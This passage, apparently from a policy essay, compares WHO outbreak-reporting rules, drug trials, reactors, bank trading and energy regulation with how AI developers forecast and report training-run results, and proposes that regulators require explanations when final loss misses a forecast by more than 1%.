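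If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, the state must always report even a single case. The regulations combine a judgement about surprise with a fixed list. A government could similarly require AI developers to report a result if it either exceeds their forecast or reaches a dangerous level.

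The state decides whether an outbreak is unexpected after seeing it, using questions such as whether the disease is more severe than expected or unusual for the season. It doesn't file a forecast, and nobody approves its idea of what is normal. A government that wanted to delay reporting could describe an odd cluster of pneumonia as ordinary winter illness, and no earlier record would contradict it.

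The WHO can't fine a state for staying silent, and a state that does report may suffer for it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The regulations partly address this by letting the WHO use other sources and ask the state to verify them. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a local health commission's website, and asked China for information the next day. Outsiders have fewer ways to discover what an unreleased AI model can do than to detect an outbreak, which brings patients to hospitals.

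### How AI training runs compare

The table sets the five regimes beside AI training runs as they stand at the end of 2026.

| Field | How often results test a forecast | Approval in advance | Who measures the result | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | At each serious reaction | Regulators approve the list | Trial doctors, who report to the sponsor | Urgent report |
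| Reactor cores | After each refuelling, then at intervals | Regulator approves the margin | Operator, under inspection | Safety review, possibly shutdown |
| Bank trading | Every trading day | Supervisor approves the model | Bank, under detailed rules | More capital, or loss of the model |
| Energy networks | Once per price control | Regulator makes its own estimate | Company accounts | Lower profit |
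| Outbreaks | At each event | None | The state, though the WHO can use other sources | Notification, but no fine for silence |
| AI training runs | A few times a year per developer | None | Developer, sometimes with invited assessors | Nothing outside the company |

Independent measurement is the condition that AI developers come closest to meeting. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and government institutes test some models, but the companies can withdraw the assessors' access. In a drug trial, by contrast, doctors must tell the sponsor about serious events, and the sponsor can't run the trial without the doctors.

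Frequency is the hardest condition to meet. A developer that trains three large models a year would need 83 years to produce the 250 results that a bank produces in one year, and even with 250 results the Basel Committee is unsure about many banks' risk models. Forecasting one AI model's scores on many tests doesn't make up the difference, because the scores tend to rise together. In this respect AI resembles Ofgem's price controls, where each company filed a forecast only once in several years.

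A legislature could supply the other two conditions, prior approval and penalties, which no current law provides for capability forecasts. But approval requires officials who can tell a reasonable forecast from a padded one. Bank supervisors can review a year of daily results before they approve a bank's model, while an AI regulator might have three or four results from earlier AI models, each trained somewhat differently.

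Drug regulators don't need long statistical records because they decide what sponsors may call expected. Reactor operators also produce few results compared with banks, but their regulator sets a narrow margin and requires them to explain a miss in either direction. An AI regulator could adopt both practices now for the quantities that developers predict well. For example, if developers had to explain any final loss more than 1% above or below their forecast, Marin's 0.2% error would be well within the limit. A miss of more than 1% would show that the run had not gone as planned, even if it revealed little about what the model could do.
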